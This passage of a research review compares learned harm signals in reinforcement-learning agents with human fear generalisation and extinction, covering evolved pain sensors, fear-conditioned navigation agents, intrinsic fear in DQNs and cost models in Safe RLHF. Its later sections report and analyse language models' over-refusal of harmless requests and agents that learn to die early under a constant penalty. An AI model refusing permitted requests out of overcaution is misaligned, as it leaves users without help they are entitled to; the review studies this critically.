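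Each sensor takes readings from the knee, such as stress, strain and shear, and updates its activity $a_i$ at every step:

$$a_i(t) = (1-\beta_i)\,a_i(t-1) + \beta_i\,\sigma\big(\alpha_i(w_i \cdot x_t - \theta_i)\big)$$

The readings are $x_t$, and $w_i$ determines how much each one matters to the sensor. The threshold is $\theta_i$, and $\alpha_i$ controls how sharply the sensor responds around it. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta_i$ sets how fast the sensor reacts. Suppose $\beta_i$ is 0.2, and $\sigma$'s output is 0.9 under a heavy load and 0 at rest. One step under the load takes the sensor from 0 to 0.18, and five steps in a row take it to 0.61, so a long strain registers much more strongly than a brief jolt.

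The harm signal, $c_t$, is a weighted average of the 64 sensors. It lowers the agent's reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - \lambda_c\, c_t - \lambda_D\, \Delta D_t - \lambda_m\, y_t$$

The last two terms penalize the actual damage in that step, $\Delta D_t$, and a risk estimate, $y_t$, based on the agent's memory of similar episodes. The $\lambda$ values are fixed weights. After the agent has learned, the outer loop scores the sensors by the agent's task performance minus a multiple of its total damage.

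True damage therefore appears in both the agent's reward and the outer loop's score. The outer loop needs some standard, so including damage in its score is reasonable. But including it in the reward as well makes the results much harder to interpret, because the agent could learn to protect its knee using the damage penalty alone.

The outer loop also ran for only 20 generations of 16 candidates, while the released set of sensors contains 1,536 evolved numbers. A complete ranking of 16 candidates provides at most 44 bits of information, so the whole search provided fewer than 900 bits, or little more than half a bit per evolved number. Byrnes's argument about the limits of outer loops applies here. Much of the fine detail in the sensors probably reflects chance, and the roles the paper assigns to groups of sensors, such as "Damage Monitor", need independent support.

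#### A quieter signal

Over five runs, the evolved sensors gave a mean signal of 0.18, compared with 0.49 for hand-designed ones. Maass and colleagues call this an improvement in efficiency. Their efficiency figures, 5.7 and 2.1 respectively, are close to 1 divided by the mean signal, so a broken sensor stuck at 0.01 would have an efficiency of about 100.

A low signal is good only when the agent is safe, so the mean signal alone cannot show which sensors are better. We would also need to know how often the sensors miss danger, which the paper does not report. Task performance was slightly higher with the evolved sensors, by about 3 percentage points.

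Another experiment removed parts of the system one at a time and ran each version ten times. One of these parts was a predictive component, which compares the knee's readings with those expected from a healthy knee.

| Version | Mean signal | False-alarm rate | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.17 | Not given | 0.166 |
| Hand-designed sensors | 0.18 | Not given | 0.012 |
| Without memory | 0.51 | 0.553 | 0.164 at age 20, 0.488 at age 60 |
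| Without prediction | 0.51 | 0.555 | Not given |
| Without the harm signal | None | None | −0.024 |

Hand-designed sensors were nearly as quiet here as evolved ones, and the paper does not explain why they had averaged 0.49 before. They still led to much worse performance than the full system did, so the evolved sensors' advantage in this experiment cannot have come from quietness. The version without memory had a signal three times as strong as the full system's. At age 20 it performed about as well as the full system's average, and at age 60 it performed much better.

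Maass and colleagues take the false-alarm rates of about 0.55 as a sign that the alarm becomes less selective without memory or prediction. That may be right, but the paper neither defines a false alarm nor gives the full system's rate for comparison. If a false alarm is any strong signal in a safe state, turning down all the sensors would lower the rate but cause more misses.

The last row of the table gives more support to the idea of a pain-like signal. Agents that got feedback only from actual damage did worst of all, which suggests that a warning before the damage helps agents learn. But they may also have done worst because they had less information. In the knee task, the agent normally observes only the harm signal and the worker's age, so taking the signal away removed a penalty and probably also most of the agent's information about its knee.

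The predictive component seems to have reduced damage. Agents over 60 accumulated 4.01 units of damage without it and −0.045 with it. This is the paper's most direct evidence that part of the signal tracks harm. But damage as the paper defines it cannot be negative, so the −0.045 needs an explanation before anyone relies on the comparison.

#### Slowing down with age

The simulated loads on the knee grow with age, and the agents responded by working less hard. Their average work intensity fell from 0.642 at age 20 to 0.528 at age 80, a drop of 18%, and the share of light work rose from 12.9% to 25.7%. The paper's conclusion instead gives the drop in preferred work intensity as 23%, and its abstract gives the same figure for high-risk actions.

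It is unclear how the signal itself changes with age. In the main text, the evolved signal changes by only 0.006 over the worker's life, compared with 0.19 for the hand-designed one, and the paper counts this as a strength. In an appendix, the evolved signal rises from 0.13 at age 20 to 0.95 at age 80, and the paper presents this as confirmation that the sensors encode the growing risk. Either pattern might be desirable, but each needs a different explanation of what the sensors do.

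The same appendix reports that agents with ten times as much training chose actions of about 0.99 at every age, and it calls these actions protective. But if 0.99 means nearly full work intensity, as the scale in the main text suggests, the longer training removed the slowing down.

Maass and colleagues acknowledge several limits, including the simplified knee, the single choice of how hard to work, and the lack of human data. They also tested the sensors on a healthy knee, a knee with a torn ligament and a knee with an overloaded meniscus. The signal stayed about equally stable with age in all three, but the evolutionary training had included all three conditions, so the sensors were not tested on a new kind of injury.

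### Withholding some harms

Researchers could check whether an outer loop produces a signal that tracks harm by evolving the signal with some harms missing and then testing it on those harms. For example, the outer loop could run in a simulation with seven kinds of harm, and new agents could then learn from the finished signal in a world with those seven and three more.

The new agents' reward must not include true damage, or they could learn about the three withheld harms from it. The experimenters should record the damage without showing it to the agents. The withheld harms must also affect the sensor readings, since no signal can respond to something that doesn't change its inputs. The experimenters can make these harms as frequent as they like in the test, which avoids the problem of sampling.

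The results need two points of comparison: agents with no harm signal, and agents with a signal that evolved on all ten harms. If $D$ is the damage from the three withheld harms, the share of the possible protection that the signal provides is

$$\frac{D_{\text{no signal}} - D_{\text{seven harms}}}{D_{\text{no signal}} - D_{\text{ten harms}}}$$

Suppose agents suffer 50 such injuries with no signal and 10 with the signal that evolved on all ten harms. If they suffer 18 with the signal that evolved on seven, it provides 80% of the protection that the ten-harm signal does, and the outer loop has found something general about harm. If they suffer 46, it provides 10%, and the signal mostly reflects the particular harms it evolved on.

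An agent that does nothing would also suffer few injuries, so the comparison is fair only between agents that perform the task about equally well. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with different sets of withheld harms, since a signal that evolved on burns might do well on scalds only because the two are similar.

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes an experiment with some of these features. A simulated population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but turned out to be harmful, and it responded appropriately to new items in its environment. However, the agents revised their reward functions while they were learning, so the experiment shows that a reward function can adapt to new conditions, but not how well a finished signal from an outer loop would handle a new harm.

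The knee simulation would suit a small version of the test. Researchers could evolve the sensors on healthy and overloaded knees, remove the damage penalty from the reward, and measure how much damage new agents do to a knee with a torn ligament. According to Maass and colleagues, a full run of evolution takes three to six hours on modern hardware.

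## Whether a learned cost extends to the right cases

Even if a cost signal registers every harm correctly, the agent still has to predict which new situations will be harmful. The next danger will rarely look exactly like the last one, so the cost predictor has to generalize from a few cases to others that resemble them. If it generalizes too narrowly, the agent will fail to avoid dangers similar to those it already knows, and if it generalizes too widely, the agent will avoid harmless things.

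Suppose two animals fall ill after eating a dark brown mushroom, and other mushrooms come in progressively paler shades. Both animals predict a cost of 1 for the original shade and avoid any shade with a predicted cost above 0.3. The first animal's prediction halves with each paler shade, so it avoids the original and the next one. The second animal's prediction for each shade is 80% of the previous one, so it avoids the original and the next five. If the three shades after the original are also poisonous, the first animal eats two poisonous shades and the second avoids two harmless ones. If only the original is poisonous, the first animal avoids one harmless shade and the second avoids five. Neither animal can tell from a single illness how far the poison extends.

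### Measuring how far a fear spreads

Psychologists call such a curve a generalisation gradient. Dunsmoor and Paz (2015), in *Fear Generalization and Anxiety*, trace the idea to Pavlov's laboratory, where animals that had learned to expect food after one tone also salivated at other tones, but less so the more the pitch differed. Guttman and Kalish tested whether animals respond this way because they can't tell the stimuli apart. They trained pigeons, which see colours well, to peck at one colour for food. The birds also pecked at colours they could distinguish from it, and the pecking fell off smoothly as the colour changed, with no sudden drop where pigeons see one colour give way to another.

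Lissek, Rabin and colleagues (2010) measured how fear varied with the size of a ring in 19 people with panic disorder and 19 healthy people. Participants saw rings of ten sizes, from 2.0 to 4.7 inches across. For half of the participants, the largest ring signalled danger and the smallest signalled safety, and for the rest it was the reverse. During training, a shock to the wrist followed the danger ring 9 times out of 12 and never followed the safety ring. The researchers then showed all ten rings, and on half of the trials they played a burst of loud noise and measured how strongly the participant blinked. People startle more when they are afraid, so a stronger blink indicates more fear.

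The table shows how much stronger the startle was for the other rings than for the safety ring, as an effect size in standard deviations. The researchers grouped the eight rings in between into pairs.

| Ring | People with panic disorder | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Danger ring | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| Nearest pair | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Second pair | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Third pair | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Farthest pair | 0.37 | 0.20 |

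Both groups feared the danger ring and the nearest pair about equally. Beyond that pair, the healthy people's fear dropped off quickly, while the patients' response to the third pair was still just statistically significant. The shapes of the two groups' fear curves also differed significantly (p = 0.03), which is better evidence than counting which pairs reached significance in each group.

The same method gave a similar result in 22 people with generalised anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent worry. In *Generalized Anxiety Disorder Is Associated With Overgeneralization of Classically Conditioned Fear*, Lissek, Kaczkurkin and colleagues found that the patients startled as much at the nearest pair as at the danger ring, while 26 healthy people startled less at the pair. Ten of the patients also had social anxiety disorder. Without those ten, the difference between the groups was no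 longer significant, but the patients' curve kept its shape, and the test was much weaker with fewer patients.

Dunsmoor and Paz list three studies that did not find wide gradients in anxious people, two of them in people with generalised anxiety disorder and one in students who scored high on anxiety. *Reduced autobiographical memory specificity is associated with impaired discrimination learning* reports no difference between patients and healthy people in a task whose outcome was neutral instead of unpleasant.

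*A meta-analysis of conditioned fear generalization in anxiety-related disorders* (2022) pooled 16 studies of 439 people with anxiety-related disorders or similar symptoms and 428 comparison participants. Fear generalised significantly more in the anxious groups, and the researchers found no feature of the patients or methods that explained why the difference was larger in some studies than in others. *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value* (Reinhart, Hutterer and colleagues, 2026) describes the increase in generalisation as modest but consistent, both in this meta-analysis and in a second one, *Fear one, fear them all* (Fraunfelter, Gerdes and Alpers, 2022).

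So the difference is probably real, but it is too small to use a wide gradient as a sign that someone has a disorder. It is also unclear whether the wide gradient or the disorder comes first. Reinhart and colleagues cite one study in which students with stronger generalisation had more anxiety symptoms six months later, and another that found no link with distress over the same period. They are now retesting people 3 to 12 years after their first session, which should give a better answer. In a study of adolescents, those with anxiety disorders responded more strongly to everything, but their fear spread in much the same pattern as other adolescents' did. The results may also depend on the measure used. *Psychometric Considerations in Assessing Fear Generalization as a Predictor of Anxiety* reports that some indices of generalisation change with how researchers transform the raw responses.

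### Confusing two things, or expecting the same from both

A person might fear a harmless dog because she mistakes it for the one that bit her, or because she knows it is a different dog but expects it to bite too. The generalization gradient could look the same in both cases, but the remedy would differ.

Laufer, Israeli and Paz (2016), in *Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms of Overgeneralization in Anxiety*, argue for the first explanation. They taught people with and without anxiety disorders that one tone meant losing money, another meant winning money and a third meant neither. They then played old and new tones and asked participants whether they had heard each one in training. Participants earned money for correct answers, according to the Weizmann Institute's *People with Anxiety Show Fundamental Differences in Perception* (2016), so mistaking a new tone for an old one cost them money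 and made them no safer. The patients still made this mistake more often than healthy people did. They also made it with tones that resembled the winning one, which caution about losses cannot explain.

The sample was small. The Lincoln Daily News reports that it included 28 patients and 16 healthy people, and that the healthy group had taken part earlier, in a similar experiment. But other evidence suggests that bad experiences can blur perception. Dunsmoor and Paz describe an experiment in which people who smelled something unpleasant after a tone became worse at distinguishing that tone from similar ones.

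Verra, Spitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, favour the second explanation. Their 140 participants, none with a current diagnosis of mental illness, learned that a flower-like shape of medium spikiness sometimes screamed. They then rated how likely rounder and spikier flowers were to scream. Beforehand, the researchers had adjusted the shapes individually so that each participant could tell neighbouring ones apart 60% or 80% of the time.

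Verra and colleagues looked at single ratings because averages would hide the difference between the two explanations. If people sometimes mistake a new flower for the dangerous one, they should give it the full rating on some trials and zero on others, whereas if they expect similar flowers to behave similarly, they should give it a middling rating every time. The second pattern was the better fit for about 85% of the gradients, and inference from similarity mainly explained the link between trait anxiety (a person's general tendency to be anxious) and wide generalisation.

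Many of these gradients kept rising past the flower that had been paired with a scream, usually because the participant suspected that an even spikier or rounder flower would be worse. This is a sensible guess for a stove, where hotter means more dangerous, but a poor one for mushrooms, where a more extreme appearance doesn't mean more poison.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Laufer and colleagues tested patients, while Verra and colleagues tested volunteers and dropped a third of them after the first session based on their performance on the perception task. That probably removed many of the people most likely to confuse the shapes. Laufer and colleagues also asked people to identify a sound, whereas Verra and colleagues asked them to predict an outcome, so each study's task was better suited to detecting the mechanism that the study reported.

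An engineer whose agent avoids harmless things faces the same question and can answer it more directly, by training a small classifier to distinguish harmless scenes from dangerous ones using the network's internal activity. If the network represents a harmless scene and a dangerous one almost identically, training it to assign a low cost to the harmless scene will also lower the cost of the dangerous one, and the agent needs better sensors or a better internal representation. If the network represents the scenes differently and the dangerous scene's high cost has merely spread to the harmless one, some labelled examples of the harmless scene may be enough to correct it.

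### A fear signal from 38 examples

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, built an agent whose fear had to generalise from very little. The agent moves through a simulated street scene called Sidewalk, seeing only what is in front of it. It earns a reward for reaching a goal, and the reward shrinks the longer it takes. If it walks into the road, the episode ends without a penalty, so an ordinary learner has no penalty to teach it that the road is bad.

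The researchers wanted the agent to learn this without dying first, as a child learns from a parent's warning. They recorded 38 short sequences in which an agent approached the road in three moves, and 38 in which it moved in another direction. A neural network with a memory learned to tell the two kinds apart. While the agent explored, the network compared the agent's last few views with the stored examples and estimated the probability that the agent was approaching danger. If the probability passed a threshold, the agent received a penalty.

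People trained this network on examples to supply a cost signal. The agent learns from the network's penalties but cannot correct them, however many harmless moves it makes. The accuracy of the penalties on the rest of the street therefore depends on how well the 38 examples of each kind represent it.

Using sequences instead of single images was meant to prevent one sort of overgeneralisation, in which the mere sight of a car is penalised. Drivers have to look at other cars and pass close to them, so such a penalty would make driving impossible. A sequence can show whether a driver is heading for a hazard or only seeing it.

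Sanchez and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.25 to 0.95. The lower the threshold, the less something has to resemble the dangerous examples to be penalised. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes, with a limit of 150 steps per episode. The older design, by some of the same researchers, is a fear signal that uses single images.

| Agent | Steps per episode | Total fear penalty per episode | Reward from the goal |
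|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 ± 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Low threshold (0.25) | 129 ± 9 | −6.2 | 0.001 |
| Middle threshold (0.60) | 135 ± 11 | −3.6 | 0.000 |
| High threshold (0.95) | 108 ± 7 | −9.5 | 0.001 |
| Older design | 61 ± 19 | −29.6 | 0.000 |

Agents with a low or middle threshold stayed alive somewhat longer than agents without fear. Agents with a high threshold died slightly sooner and collected more penalties, even though a high threshold penalises fewer situations, so they must have spent more time heading for the road. Almost no run reached the goal at any setting. For comparison, earlier methods that started from a known good policy earned about 0.77.

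The paper compares the low threshold to generalised anxiety disorder, in which patients may treat irrelevant features as signs of danger. The results support this comparison only weakly. If it holds, the most fearful agent should be the most avoidant and last the longest. The paper's text says that it did, but in the table the agent with the middle threshold lasted about 7 steps longer, a gap smaller than the spread in either agent's results. The paper also says that low thresholds made agents less likely to find the goal, but rewards were so close to zero that there was little success to reduce.

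A long episode is ambiguous, because an agent would last all 150 steps whether it stood still or explored every safe part of the street. To show overgeneralisation, the researchers would need to count how often the agent avoided harmless places.

Changing the threshold also differs from changing the gradient. In the mushroom example, an animal could avoid more shades because its predictions fade more slowly or because it now avoids anything above 0.1 instead of 0.3. The experiments with rings measure how quickly fear fades, whereas Sanchez and colleagues changed only the threshold, which is how much resemblance it takes to trigger a penalty. They could get closer to the human experiments by showing the trained network a graded series of scenes, from walking straight toward the road to walking directly away, and plotting its output for each.

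### A penalty that never switches off

The most useful result in the paper is that agents with the older design died about twice as fast as agents with no fear. That design's signal always produced some penalty, even in safe places. The researchers explain that this penalized the agent for staying alive, so it did best by ending the episode.

The figures in the table give an average penalty of about 0.49 per step. Suppose the penalty is exactly 0.5 on every step, and compare an agent that walks into the road in 10 steps, one that stays safe until the time limit, and one that reaches the goal in 60 steps for a reward of 0.6. The last column shows what would happen if the penalty applied only on the final three steps towards the road.

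| Behaviour | Steps | Total with the penalty always on | Total with the penalty only near the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk into the road | 10 | −5 | −1.5 |
| Stay safe | 150 | −75 | 0 |
| Reach the goal | 60 | −29.4 | 0.6 |

When the penalty is always on, dying is by far the best option and staying safe is the worst. The selective penalty reverses this order. Both versions penalise walking into the road, so an engineer who checked only dangerous scenes would find nothing wrong with either.

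A much smaller penalty in safe places can do the same damage. If it is 0.01 per step, and the penalty near the road is no higher, the total is 0 for reaching the goal, −0.1 for walking into the road and −1.5 for staying safe. Reaching the goal is narrowly the best choice, but an agent has to find the goal before it can learn that. Until then, it learns from experience that dying early is better than surviving, and almost none of these agents found the goal.

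This is the same arithmetic as for the robot that hurries to an exit because it loses a point at every step, except that here the nearest exit is death. In general, if the unavoidable penalty is $p$ per step, dying after $T_d$ steps beats surviving for $T_s$ steps unless death carries an extra penalty greater than

$$p\,(T_s - T_d)$$

With 0.5 per step, the extra penalty would have to exceed 70. An engineer could add one, but the agent would have to die to learn about it, which the fear signal was supposed to prevent. A simpler remedy is to make the signal exactly zero in safe places. A threshold does this as long as the signal in safe scenes stays below it.

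Whether the signal falls to zero far from danger can therefore matter more than how widely it spreads. A signal that spreads too far around each danger makes an agent timid, but if the signal never quite reaches zero, the agent can become reckless when reckless action would let it escape the signal.

### Cost models for language models

Language models also learn from costs that have to generalise. Companies commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score has to cover both how helpful and how harmful an answer is.

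*Safe RLHF* (2023) separated the two. It trained a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a cost model on judgments of harm. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the rule for training the cost model. For a request $x$ with a more harmful answer $a$ and a less harmful answer $b$, the training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(c(x,a) - c(x,b)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_a\, c(x,a)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_b\, c(x,b)\big)$$

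Here $c$ is the cost, $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $s$ is 1 for an answer that people labelled unsafe and −1 for one they labelled safe. The first term pushes the more harmful answer's cost above the other's. The last two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and the costs of safe answers below it, so zero becomes the boundary between them.

The language model then learns to maximise helpfulness while its average cost stays below a limit $d$. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, the method turns this into a single score,

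$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big(c(x,y) - d\big)$$

in which $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ and the weight $\lambda$ changes during training. If the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more. Once the cost is back under the limit, $\lambda$ falls.

Suppose someone asks how to "kill" a computer program that has frozen. A helpful answer has a reward of 3 and a refusal has a reward of 0. Both should have a cost of −1, but the cost model gives the answer a cost of 1 because "kill" appeared mostly in violent requests in its training data. Leaving out $d$, which affects both equally, the answer scores $3 - \lambda$ and the refusal scores $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is 1, the answer scores 2 and the refusal scores 1. If $\lambda$ rises to 2 because the model's replies to other requests are too harmful on average, the answer scores 1 and the refusal scores 2. With the correct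 cost of −1, the answer would score higher than the refusal at any $\lambda$.

In this example, the agent refuses needlessly because the cost model assigns a cost to a harmless case and other cases have pushed $\lambda$ high enough for that mistake to decide the outcome. Lowering $\lambda$ would remove the refusal but also weaken the penalty on real harm. Correcting the cost model would remove the refusal without weakening that penalty.

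A limit on the average also has a weakness, because low-cost answers can offset a high-cost one. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors to the method, including one that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### Refusing harmless requests

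Over-refusal is the rejection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the example "How to kill a python process", which is about software. It reports that training a model to refuse a larger share of harmful requests often makes it refuse more of these harmless ones too.

In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 requests from ten public test sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the requests in XSTest, an older set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of the same kind. They refused between 59.7% and 98.4% of requests in the harmful sets.

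The gap between the two harmless sets suggests that developers have largely fixed the familiar examples but not the general problem. Alternatively, the newer requests may be harder to judge because they are closer to real harm. The models also failed to refuse some requests in the harmful sets, though not all of those requests got harmful answers. Jordan counted a response as a refusal only if two judge models both labeled it one, and the judges could instead label it partial compliance or a request for clarification.

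Models that accept spoken requests may have more trouble. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless audio requests that seemed harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. On the benchmark's combined score for needless refusals and missed harms, three models averaged below 50, and six fell between 50 and 60.

Researchers need to know both how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it accepts harmful ones to tell whether it is bad at recognising harm or just cautious. A model that refuses half of all harmless look-alikes might have a low threshold for refusing, or it might be unable to distinguish them from harmful requests.

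Some refusals have causes other than the language model's own training. According to Jordan, most of the needless refusals by Anthropic's Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult set of harmless requests, came from a separate classifier. Retraining the model would not have removed those refusals. *AOR-Bench* found that the developer's standing instructions to a model affected how often it over-refused, and that adding a written description of the background reduced needless refusals on average in every model. A model that answers once it has more context was already able to recognize that the request was harmless.

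Jordan also cites research that found that a single direction in a language model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a request, and that the model represents the request's harmfulness separately. Rewording a request without changing its content can change whether the model refuses. So a model might refuse a request it represents as harmless, somewhat as a person with a phobia may fear a spider they know is harmless.

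### Where fear and refusal are alike

In both fear generalisation and over-refusal, a learner has met some harmful cases and has to decide how far to extend its response to new ones. The examples alone do not determine where the boundary lies. Extending the response further catches more real dangers but also more harmless look-alikes.

Similar training may help both people and language models. *Training discrimination diminishes maladaptive avoidance of innocuous stimuli* found that teaching people to distinguish similar cues made them avoid harmless ones less. *Reducing Generalization of Conditioned Fear* (Herzog, Andreatta and colleagues, 2021) reports that feedback makes such training more useful. For language models, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* proposes an extra training stage that contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones that look like them. This kind of training targets the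 distinction between harmful and harmless cases, whereas a general instruction to be less cautious only reduces caution towards both.

But similarity means different things in the two cases. Lissek and colleagues changed only the size of a ring, in equal steps. Nobody has an equally simple scale for comparing a request about a murder plot with one about a frozen computer program. Two requests can share nearly all their words but differ completely in meaning, or share no words and mean the same thing. Human fear can also spread through meaning, as when someone who fears spiders becomes uneasy in a forest, but most laboratory gradients are based only on physical resemblance.

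Calling an over-refusing model "anxious" suggests further similarities that the evidence doesn't support. In the experiments with rings, patients and healthy people had the same training but showed different gradients, so the difference came from the people themselves. A model's refusals reflect what its developers labelled as harmful and how heavily they penalised it. Ordinary use also doesn't produce extinction in a model with fixed weights. A person who is afraid of dogs may lose the fear after repeatedly meeting friendly ones, but the model can receive thousands of harmless questions about frozen programs and refuse the next one just as readily.

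Researchers could test the closer comparison by writing graded series of requests. Each series would start with a clearly harmful request and change one relevant fact at a time, such as who is asking for a dose of medicine or why they need it, until people agreed that the last version was harmless. Plotting the refusal rate at each step would give a gradient. The researchers could then give the model extra refusal training, using only requests from the harmful end, and plot the rates again. If refusals rose mostly for the nearest versions, the training would have widened the gradient around the harmful cases, as panic disorder seems to widen the fear gradient for rings. If refusals rose even for requests unrelated to the series, the training would have made the model more inclined to refuse in general, and the effect would resemble fear generalisation mostly in name.

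## How long an agent should remember harm

Retention is how long an agent keeps a record of harm after the harmful activity has stopped. Even a cost predictor that covers the right cases can retain its predictions for too short or too long a time. An agent that forgets a danger too soon gets hurt again in the same way, while one that remembers it for too long avoids things that have become safe, and the avoidance trap can make that permanent. Animals can retain a fear long after it seems to have gone, but some common artificial agents forget their worst accidents within a single training run.

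### Fears that come back

The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that extinction erases the original learning. *The computational nature of memory modification* calls this the rule's main weakness, since researchers widely accept that the prediction is wrong.

*Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) describes four ways an animal's fear of a tone paired with shock can return after extinction. The fear may return because time has passed (spontaneous recovery) or because the animal hears the tone in a different place (renewal). A shock without the tone can also bring it back (reinstatement). If the tone and shock occur together again, the animal often relearns the fear faster than it first learned it.

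Fear can return even after prolonged extinction. In one experiment, animals learned to fear a cue after eight pairings with a harmful event, and the fear disappeared after about 20 harmless presentations. Even after 84, it returned when the animals went back to the place where they had learned it. Other researchers have seen fear return this way after more than 160 harmless presentations. The effect of extinction also fades with time. *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions* describes rats that were tested again 7 to 28 days after a first test, and concludes that extinction suppresses fear only temporarily.

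The effect in people seems weaker. Students who feared spiders had one session of gradual exposure to a tarantula, either in a room or on an outdoor patio. A week later, about 30% of the distress they had lost came back when they met the spider in the other place, compared with 7.5% in the same place. Bouton points out that experiments on people rarely return them to the place where the fear began, which is the strongest test in animals.

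On his account, an extinguished cue has two meanings, much as a shout of "Fire!" means one thing in a cinema and another at a shooting range. The surroundings determine which meaning the animal retrieves. The meaning it learned first carries over easily to new places and times, but the second is more like an exception that applies only where the animal learned it.

The return of fear is weak evidence for a special memory that evolved to keep track of harm, because responses to food can return in the same way. This can happen when a tone first signals food and later signals a shock. Animals seem to preserve whatever they learned first, whether or not it involved danger. A persistent fear can still look like a safeguard, since an animal that has found a cue harmless in one place has little evidence about other places.

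Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, argue that relapse is an adaptation to unpredictable surroundings. Bumblebees and elephants return to places where food has run out, because it may have grown back. This is a convincing reason to keep an old memory of food. The argument is less developed for fear, and relapse can harm patients. Anselme and Güntürkün report that roughly 19–62% of patients who benefit from exposure therapy later relapse when they encounter what they feared.

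If extinction leaves the first memory in place, therapists should try to make the second one easier to retrieve. Bouton suggests holding sessions in several places, spacing them out, and giving patients reminders of the treatment. In a study of social drinkers, repeated exposure to the sight and smell of beer in one room reduced their urge to drink and their salivation. Between 69% and 92% of the reduction disappeared in a different room, but less disappeared when the drinkers had the same distinctive pencil and clipboard as in the first room.

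A machine can have a two-part memory of this kind. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, gives trained agents one that stores two numbers for each situation. The first, $P$, is the worst pain the agent has felt there. The second, $U$, is a record of safety. When the agent feels pain of intensity $i$, the numbers change as follows:

$$P \leftarrow \max(P,\, i) \qquad\qquad U \leftarrow (1-\lambda_1)\,U + \lambda_2\,(1-i)$$

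The last term applies only while the agent is in the situation. The agent's avoidance is a weighted difference between $P$ and $U$, limited to values between 0 and 1.

Suppose both weights are 1, both $\lambda$ values are 0.1, and an injury sets $P$ to 0.8. Sixteen harmless visits raise $U$ to 0.81, and avoidance falls to zero. If the agent then stays away for ten steps, $U$ fades to 0.28 and avoidance climbs back to 0.52. Because $P$ never falls, avoidance returns without a new injury, much as fear does in spontaneous recovery.

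### Agents that forget catastrophes

Many artificial agents forget harm too soon. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns from a store of its recent experiences. As it gets better at avoiding accidents, ordinary experiences replace the old accidents in the store. The network's estimates then drift, and eventually the agent tries the dangerous action again. A larger penalty doesn't prevent this, because the penalty is lost along with the accident. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car that would have to hit pedestrians occasionally to remember that it shouldn't.

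They demonstrated the problem in a simple game. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right and can step left or right. The reward grows with height, but a player who goes too far right falls off. The solution is to go right below a certain height and left above it. The DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but with further training it began to go right at every height.

Their remedy, which they call intrinsic fear, is a second network that estimates the probability that a catastrophe is near. Whenever the agent has a catastrophe, the last few states before it go into a separate danger store, which never discards anything. States from further back go into a safe store. The second network trains on equal numbers from each, and its output, $F$, lowers the value that the DQN learns for an action:

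$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $Q(s', a')$ is the estimated value of taking action $a'$ in the next state $s'$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. In the hill game, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 runs.

In a task where an agent balances a pole on a cart, a warning five steps before the pole fell came too late to save it, so Lipton and colleagues extended the danger zone to 20 steps. They also replayed catastrophes to an ordinary DQN more often, but this did not help. It seems the agent needed to remember what led up to an accident as well as the accident itself.

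In three Atari games, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than those without it. They also lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as the agents without it. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agents may have found it worthwhile to trade lives for points. As with the separate fear system, a large enough reward can outweigh the memory of danger.

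Intrinsic fear can also make an agent so cautious that it loses reward. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss when the fear network is accurate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, the average loss is at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ per step. With the Atari setting of $\lambda = 0.5$ and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the limit is 0.005. In the hill game $\lambda$ was 40, so the same $\varepsilon$ gives a limit of 0.4, which is too high to guarantee much.

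A store that never discards a danger can also preserve a false alarm. Suppose the danger store holds 100 states, 10 of them from a particular doorway, and the safe store holds 10,000, of which 100 are from the doorway. Only 10 of the 110 doorway states, or 9%, came shortly before a catastrophe. But the network is trained on equal numbers of states from each store, so the doorway makes up 10% of its dangerous examples and 1% of its safe ones. A network that fits these examples perfectly will estimate the doorway's danger at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%.

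If the agent then avoids the doorway while its safe store grows to 100,000 states, the doorway's share of the safe examples falls to 0.1% and the estimated danger rises to 99%, even though nothing bad has happened in the meantime. An engineer could correct for this by adjusting the network's output to the true frequency of danger, so that the agent still remembers the harm for a long time but doesn't overestimate the risk.

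### What memory adds to pain

The main experiment in Maass's paper measures how much of the benefit of feeling pain depends on remembering it. It follows the simulation of a bricklayer's knee, but the workers are now floor layers, and their decision rule stays fixed for life.

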